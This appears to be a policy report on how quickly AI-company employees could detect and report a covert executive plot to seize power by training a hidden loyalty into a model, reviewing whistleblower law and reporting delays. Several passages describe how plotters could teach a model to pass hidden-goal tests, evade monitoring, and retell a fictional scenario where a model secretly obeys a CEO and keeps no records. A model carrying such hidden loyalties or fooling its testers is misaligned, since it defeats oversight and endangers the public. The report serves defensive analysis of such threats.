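A covert seizure of power fits this definition badly. It might destroy fair elections without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The model would also have human oversight, although the overseers would be the executives plotting the seizure. A lawyer could argue that the model was evading its developer's control, since it hid its loyalty to them from the rest of the company. The executives would answer that they run the company and the model was doing as they asked. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

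Anna would have a better case if she reported a broken rule, because SB 53 also protects covered employees who report that their company has violated the law's own safety requirements. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Training runs missing from the safety reviewers' log could well breach such a framework.

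Anna would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking its published rules. She would not have to prove that there was a plot, or even mention one. The largest fine, $1 million per violation, would do little to deter people planning to take over a government, but an inquiry into the missing runs might expose the plan. This route depends on what the company wrote in its framework, and executives with something to hide could keep the wording vague.

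### Who has to answer, and when

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or national security. The law sets no deadline for reading the report or acting on it.

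The short deadlines in SB 53 apply to the company, which must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These deadlines could speed up the disclosure of an accident, but they are less likely to reveal a plot by executives, who would have to report themselves.

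Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Ben could use that channel. The Office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi, describes how to triage information about AI incidents as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

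SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation the law covers. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those the report accuses of wrongdoing.

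If Anna had used this process on 26 April, the day she told her manager, her first update would have been due around 26 May. The company could have met its duty by telling her that the investigation was continuing. If the directors had just had their quarterly briefing, they might not have seen her report until late July. By then, the regulator in the invented case had already halted the sale.

The rule against showing a report to the people accused in it works only if the reporter knows whom to accuse. If Anna had reported the odd entries in the bill before she knew who was behind them, the company could lawfully have sent her report to the plotters.

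### Protection after a dismissal

SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation. An employee need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from speaking. In an emergency, an order that restored her access to the office within a week or two would help more than damages several years later.

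Another gap in the protection could matter in a case like Anna's. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If the US government were buying the model under a contract with strict secrecy terms, the company might claim that those terms overrode the law.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, covers a version amended six days before the hearing. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about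 their rights.

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about eligibility by leaving California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, including their right to report violations of SB 53. Ben could therefore tell the authorities that the company was breaking its safety framework and still be protected from retaliation. He would not be protected if he reported a grave danger that involved no violation of the law, so the narrow definition matters most for plots that are not yet illegal.

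### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill much of that gap. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief would be enough, even if mistaken.

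A secret attempt to take over a government would surely endanger national security, so Anna would not need to identify a law the executives had broken. Chloe might have a second ground, because the bill covers any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", and unlogged access for three executives looks like such a lapse.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to anyone at the company whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. Like SB 53, it does not list journalists or private evaluators, and it sets no deadline for recipients to act.

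A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, who would have to notify the employer and everyone else named in the complaint. If the worker had no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who was fired on 26 April and complained that day, for example, could not sue until late October. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration.

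The federal AI whistleblower bill offers no award for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Insiders therefore can't gain a larger award by waiting for wrongdoing to grow, but they also have less reason to risk reporting it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill and argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from approaching the government. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending as of 5 November, according to Legal 500.

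Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Senate failed to start debating the bill in July and still had not done so by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI safety laws, but says divided government makes their timing uncertain.

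A federal law could also override California's. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have replaced state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By December its sponsor had revised it so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe, including those of American developers. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, so anyone who used the tool earlier could not count on that protection.

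The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition fits a seizure of power much better than California's, which is based on deaths and dollars of damage. An employee could report that the company had hidden a dangerous training project from its own risk assessment, even if the project itself was legal. However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and plotters inside a government might try to use that exception.

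European protection would also be hard to use from California. Anna could report to the AI Office from San Francisco, but the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and an American court might not enforce them against her employer. The Directive also gives authorities months to respond, so even an on-time reply could arrive too late.

### Company policies

A company's own policy can offer more than the law requires, such as a direct line to an independent director. SB 53 requires large developers to create an anonymous reporting process but not to publish its rules. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have done so since.

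Some policies let staff bypass a compromised official. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. Such a route would help against one dishonest official, but much less against a chief executive with allies on the board.

Company policies cannot lawfully stop covered employees in California from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about the dangers and violations that SB 53 covers. Staff have much less protection when they talk to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Staff would need a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator before an emergency starts, because asking for permission during one could alert the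 people under suspicion.

### Independent advice

The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders find legal support. It also runs Third Opinion, a service where they can anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. Such advice could shorten recognition time. On 22 March, Anna could have asked what might innocently explain training runs that appear in a company's bills but not in its safety log. An expert could have told her what else to check, though a question that specific might have identified her if it leaked.

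AIWI accepts messages by encrypted email, through the Signal app and through a form on the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from. It gives no response times for these channels. AIWI cannot order a company to stop an activity, so an insider who contacts it still has to reach someone with that power.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns that staff could raise, how they judge those concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers.

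A survey like this could show whether staff know their company's policy and feel able to tell a real danger from a false alarm. It would be less reliable for measuring how common those views are, because employees choose whether to take part and can skip any question, including which company they work for. People who already worry about safety may be more likely to reply, while the most frightened may stay away. AIWI tries to filter out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off the careful employees it most wants to hear from.

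### Having someone ready to listen

Better protection should persuade more people to report, but a report also has to reach someone who can deal with it in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, a witness has a 20% chance of reporting a plot and the recipient has a 10% chance of acting before it is too late. The plot then has a 2% chance of failing because of her report. A law that raised her chance of reporting to 30% would increase that to 3%. If instead the recipient was ready to act and had a 50% chance of doing so in time, it would increase to 10%. Both changes together would increase it to 15%. A good recipient would probably also make her more willing to report.

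*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would station government evaluators at AI companies to test models before they are used. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An employee could report a concern to an evaluator in the same building, who would already know what a training run is and might have access to the records.

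The evaluators would need clear authority to receive reports from staff, and a secure line to someone outside the company. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could be in place much sooner, but they would be private firms, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private auditors among the people to whom staff can safely report. Government evaluators would fit the federal bill better, but Anna could not safely report to one if the plotters had allies in the government.

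## Whether AI company staff could act within days or weeks

A plot at an AI company could fail if one employee told the right outsider in time. The chance of that depends on how many employees would see any part of the plot and how long each would take to act.

### How a few people could do it

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how AI could help people seize power. Davidson also explained the danger in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46*. People who seize power today need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep working for them, and any of those soldiers or officials may refuse. Advanced AI systems could do much of this work, and they would not refuse if the plotters had trained them to obey.

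A head of state could have military robots programmed to follow his personal orders. He could do this openly, and perhaps even legally. The leaders of an AI company would have to be more secretive. They could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into a model, then sell that model throughout the economy and the government. They could also keep their most capable model to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), about models that companies use internally, describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model.

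Davidson thinks the people best placed to add a hidden loyalty are those who carry out the last stages of training, which shape a model's character and goals. Ideally they would also recruit the team that tests models for hidden goals, but if they could read the testers' code, they could teach the model to pass the tests without the testers' help. Davidson admits that he doesn't know exactly how AI companies organise these teams, so his account doesn't establish how many people would be involved.

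AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario that draws on the 2025 report, has only one plotter. In July 2027 a chief executive asks an AI model whether it could make the company's other models secretly loyal to him. This model never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation. In August he tells it to go ahead. He already has most of the access the model needs, and he gets the rest from a few compliant employees in security and alignment by telling them that he is investigating spies. Only these employees see anything unusual, and like Chloe, they have been given an innocent explanation.

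Members of the AI Futures Project guess that there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI does not take over by itself. The scenario also assumes that developers can reliably choose a model's goals, that nobody else can check those goals, and that one company is far ahead of the others.

### What could expose the plot

Davidson sees a company's own staff as one obstacle to a secret loyalty in an AI model. An employee might run a test that the plotters did not expect, or look through the training records, which the plotters may be unable to delete completely. If the company had kept a copy of the model, someone might discover the loyalty five years later with a new kind of test. In 2025, Davidson thought it would be very hard to get away with a secret loyalty because models still behaved too erratically.

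The plotters would also have to trust the model. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that anyone who managed to hide a loyalty in a model should worry that the model also had hidden goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might have good evidence that the model was loyal. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* thought that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious executive, but the executive in the AI Futures story goes ahead because he fears losing control to the government.

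It's hard to say when a report would come too late. The executive in the story has more or less won by the end of August. But later that year the government sets up a committee to oversee the company, which might have had the models examined if one of the employees who gave him access had reported it. By early 2028, when rival companies get permission to test the latest model, the model is capable enough to fool them.

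A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle influence would be enough, because so many other people are competing hard for power. A model that had to act more forcefully would be easier to notice, which would give witnesses more time. Witnesses could therefore have a few days if they have to stop the secret training, or months if keeping the model out of the government and the army is enough.

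### Two invented witnesses

Two hypothetical employees illustrate how much the delay depends on what a witness sees. Dina, who tests models for safety, notices that a new model went through a stage of training that is missing from its records, and nobody can tell her why. Erik, who trains models, receives a written order from an executive to make the next model secretly obey the executive and to delete the records afterwards.

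| Stage | Dina: ambiguous plan | Erik: flagrant order |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition time | 14 days | 1 day |
| Decision time | 10 days | 2 days |
| Internal round | 30 days | 0 days |
| Hand-over time, up to the external report | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Total delay** | **68 days** | **6 days** |

These numbers are illustrative. Dina's internal round takes close to 28 days, which is how long the typical organisation in NAVEX's data takes to close a case. Her other stages are similar to Anna's. Erik skips the internal round because the order came from the top, but to act within six days he would have to find a lawyer and someone to tell quickly. Raffensperger's recording of his call with Trump became public in one day, but Raffensperger was much better placed than Erik.

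The next table compares both witnesses with three possible windows, counted from the first signs.

| Witness | 3-day window | 14-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina, 68 days | 65 days late | 54 days late | 8 days late |
| Dina with no internal round, 38 days | 35 days late | 24 days late | 22 days to spare |
| Erik, 6 days | 3 days late | 8 days to spare | 54 days to spare |

With a 60-day window, the length of the internal round matters most. If Dina halved it, she could report on day 53. Shortening her other stages would help much less. Even if she decided instantly, she would take 58 days.

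If the window is 14 days, it will have passed by the time the employee realises that something is wrong. To act in time, she would have to recognise the plan much sooner, because neither more courage nor skipping the step of reporting internally first would be enough.

Erik would recognise wrongdoing almost immediately but would still miss a three-day window. He could report on day three if he already had a lawyer and a contact who would take his call at once, and even sooner if he also did not need two days to decide.

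The recipient also needs time to act. The regulator in the invented case took 28 days to halt the sale after receiving Anna's report. If it took as long again, Dina would miss the 60-day window by six days even if she skipped the internal round, and Erik would miss the 14-day window by 20 days. A board or a newspaper might act within a day or two, but a newspaper can only publish what it knows, so someone else would still have to stop the plan.

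### How many witnesses it takes

Only one employee has to report wrongdoing outside the company in time. If 20 employees know about it and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five employees, it is 23%.

Their chances would not be independent, though, because the same things would keep all of them quiet. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the plotters hide the plan so well that nobody recognises it, and that otherwise each witness has a 10% chance of getting word out. Each witness still has a 5% chance overall, but it is less likely that at least one of them gets word out than if their chances were independent.

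| Witnesses | Independent chances | Even chance that nobody recognises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

In the last column, the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many people work at the company. A hundred employees may be no better informed than one if they all read the same falsified log and hear the same cover story.

Fear also affects everyone at once, because when a company fires someone who spoke to outsiders, every other potential witness hears about it on the same day. If this cut each person's chance of getting word out from 10% to 5%, the figure for 20 witnesses would fall from 44% to 32%.

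People may also take one another's silence for agreement. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coups succeed when soldiers expect them to. A coup leader may gather the senior officers and announce that they have all agreed to it. When nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support the coup. According to AXRP, Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest opposed the coup, because the opponents would not know how many of them there were. Employees at an AI company could make the same mistake if an executive told a meeting that the board had approved a secret project.

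If there are many witnesses, making the plan easier to recognise would help more than making each witness braver. With 20 witnesses, doubling each person's chance of getting word out from 10% to 20% would raise the overall chance from 44% to only 49%. If the plan were easier to recognise, so that the plotters could hide it only one time in five, the overall chance would rise to 70%. With five witnesses, the two changes would help about equally, bringing the overall chance to 34% and 33% respectively.

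### What could make staff quick

Employees of AI companies probably think more about catastrophes than people in most jobs. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* describes how openly they discussed the subject in September 2026. Balesni wrote on 10 September, while still at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. People like this might recognise a dangerous plan sooner than an accountant recognises a fraud. However, they worry mostly about AI systems that escape human control, and could overlook a system that was doing exactly what an executive wanted.

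Many AI company staff have already spoken to reporters, so a new witness might easily find a reporter to talk to. Wiblin argues that staff protests and press exposure can work when there is no time to wait for a government. He thinks companies listen partly because they fear losing the people they need.

AI companies have good reason to fear collective action by their staff, who would be hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers united* cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art AI. Staff have also acted together before, most successfully when they threatened to leave OpenAI unless Sam Altman came back.

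Some AI company staff could afford to lose their jobs and could pay for a lawyer immediately. But they may hold back if the company has promised them shares they do not yet own, because they could lose those shares by reporting.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of a leak grows with a project's importance and the number of people who know about it, and that building superintelligence would take a huge workforce. This is a good reason to think that a model's existence would be hard to hide, but a weaker reason to think the same of a loyalty inside the model, because thousands of people could work on it without knowing whom it would obey.

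### What could slow them down

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies will tell only a few teams, along with their leaders and security staff, what their newest systems can do. It puts the usual gap between a new capability and its public announcement at about three to nine months. If that is right, most employees would know little more about the newest model than the public does, and the few who knew more would be easy to trace after a leak.

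Staff who did see something might not know how serious it was. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, described early results from its survey of insiders in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. None was confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch did not say how many people had answered, so the percentages may come from a small group. He also mentioned a senior safety employee who saw their own difficulty in judging risks as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often saw it as a smaller one.

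Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, had this difficulty. In late 2022 he was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, and they found its refusals trivially easy to get round. He asked what safety standard the model would have to meet before release, but nobody would tell him. He did not know whom to approach until a friend who worked on AI safety suggested OpenAI's board.

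After about two months of testing, Labenz spoke to a board member. OpenAI then removed him from the programme because he had discussed the model with people outside it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, he was still considering what to do next. Labenz knew the subject well, had time to spare and did not depend on OpenAI for his income, but he still took longer to report internally than the 24 days in Dina's estimate. Her figure of 68 days may therefore be too low.

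AI could also reduce the number of human witnesses. In the AI Futures Project story, AI systems do most of the company's research, and others watch for suspicious activity. The chief executive has to get round the monitoring systems, but hardly any people are there to notice. He also has less reason to fear a walkout. Staff could force OpenAI to take Altman back because it needed them, but a company whose models could do their work might let them leave.

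Staff are therefore most likely to act quickly now, while companies still need many people and their models are hard to control. Erik might well tell someone outside the company within a week or two. Dina probably would not, and a careful plotter would try to give people orders that look like Dina's rather than Erik's.

### Ways to save time

Several proposals would shorten different parts of Dina's delay. The next table shows what they would achieve if each worked as well as its supporters could reasonably hope.

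| Change | Days saved | Dina's total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 68 days |
| Named triggers: recognition cut to 5 days, decision to 3 | 16 | 52 days |
| A seven-day limit on the internal round | 23 | 45 days |
| Outside contact and lawyer ready: hand-over cut to 3 days | 11 | 57 days |
| All of these | 50 | 18 days |

With all the changes, Dina would report after 18 days. That would leave a regulator 42 days to act in a 60-day window, but it would be four days too late for a 14-day window. If she also told the board and an outside authority on the same day, she would report after 11 days and meet the 14-day window.

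A trigger is an event that staff agree in advance to treat as serious. It might be a training run missing from the records, a request for unlogged access, or an order to make a model favour a particular person. An employee who saw one would not have to decide whether it was suspicious enough to mention. She would ask a named person for an explanation, and report the event outside the company if she did not get a good one within a week.

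The list would have to cover orders from the chief executive, and it could not make an exception for secret investigations, since that is the excuse in the AI Futures story. Plotters would read the list and try to avoid everything on it, but this would make their plan slower and more complicated and leave them with fewer plausible ways to ask for help.

Outside contacts, such as the experts AIWI finds for insiders, can help a witness before she is sure of anything. According to The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI can also put her in touch with a lawyer who works for free and, if the law permits, have the same experts explain the problem to the lawyer. An employee who had already made contact would not have to spend the little time she had to act on finding a lawyer and explaining what a training run is. Labenz thinks a service like this might have saved him from being dismissed, because he could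 have asked for advice without revealing anything confidential.

An escrow, which holds a report until someone else files a matching one, could make it easier to decide to report, but it works poorly for a small plot. If five people recognise a plan and each has a 10% chance of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report is 41%. The chance of at least two, which the escrow needs, is only 8%. To get back to 41%, the escrow would have to raise each person's chance of reporting to about 27%. This is another reason to give an escrow a short time limit.

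Evaluators who work inside a company could shorten almost every stage, since Dina could ask one about the records on the day she noticed they were missing. In a small precedent, staff from METR and a colleague from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement carried by Financial Express that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers the company had just fired were urging it to keep its promise to let outside assessors in.

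An evaluator is less useful if the company can end its access. Labenz says that when OpenAI removed him, it told him it would consider whom METR worked with when deciding whether to renew METR's access. He took this as a threat. This is only his account, and he thinks OpenAI has treated evaluators much better since. But an evaluator that expected to lose access for reporting would have a reason to wait for more evidence, just as an employee does. Staff may also be afraid to speak to evaluators after Korbak's dismissal.

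A company could also prevent anyone from acting alone. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring several people to approve access to sensitive systems, even for the chief executive. Each approver would be another witness. In the earlier calculation with shared ignorance, the chance that someone gets word out would rise from about 10% with two witnesses to 20% with five.

Davidson wants to stop the people who train models from reading the testers' code, so that they can't teach a model to pass the tests. But if the company separated its teams completely, Anna, Ben and Chloe would never share what they had seen. The company could instead hide the contents of the tests while letting all three see a full list of training runs.

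### False alarms and leaked secrets

Each of these changes would also make it easier to raise a false alarm. Koch thinks perhaps a few thousand people worldwide work closely enough with the most advanced AI to notice a critical problem. Suppose there are 3,000 and one in 100 comes across something innocent that matches a trigger each year. That would make 30 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real plot in any year were as high as one in 20, there would be about 600 false alarms for every real plot.

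A trigger should start a quick private check, and lead to an outside report only if the check fails or the company blocks it. The person who makes the check must not work for the suspects. Thirty alarms a year would be easy to handle if someone could check each one in an hour by looking at the records. If each alarm led instead to a newspaper story accusing executives of treason, the stories would ruin innocent people, and after the first few nobody would believe the next one.

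Labenz's alarm was reasonable but mistaken. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he saw that it had better safety controls than the company had shown the testers. OpenAI's refusal to answer his questions had made things look worse than they were. He had considered going to the press and is glad he didn't. OpenAI could have saved him some of those two months by answering.

Companies also have real secrets to protect. The Free Press Journal reported that, weeks before OpenAI fired its three researchers, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meetings. An outside contact who collected confidential files from several AI companies would be an obvious target for spies. Someone could also make a false report to get a rival removed or to find out who was willing to talk.

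A witness can often leave out the most valuable secrets. To show that a training run was missing from the log, Anna would need to give its date, its cost and the name of whoever approved it, but not the design of the model. Dina could do much the same. Erik would have to hand over the order itself. A competitor would learn very little from it about how to build an AI, but the executive could see exactly who had reported him.
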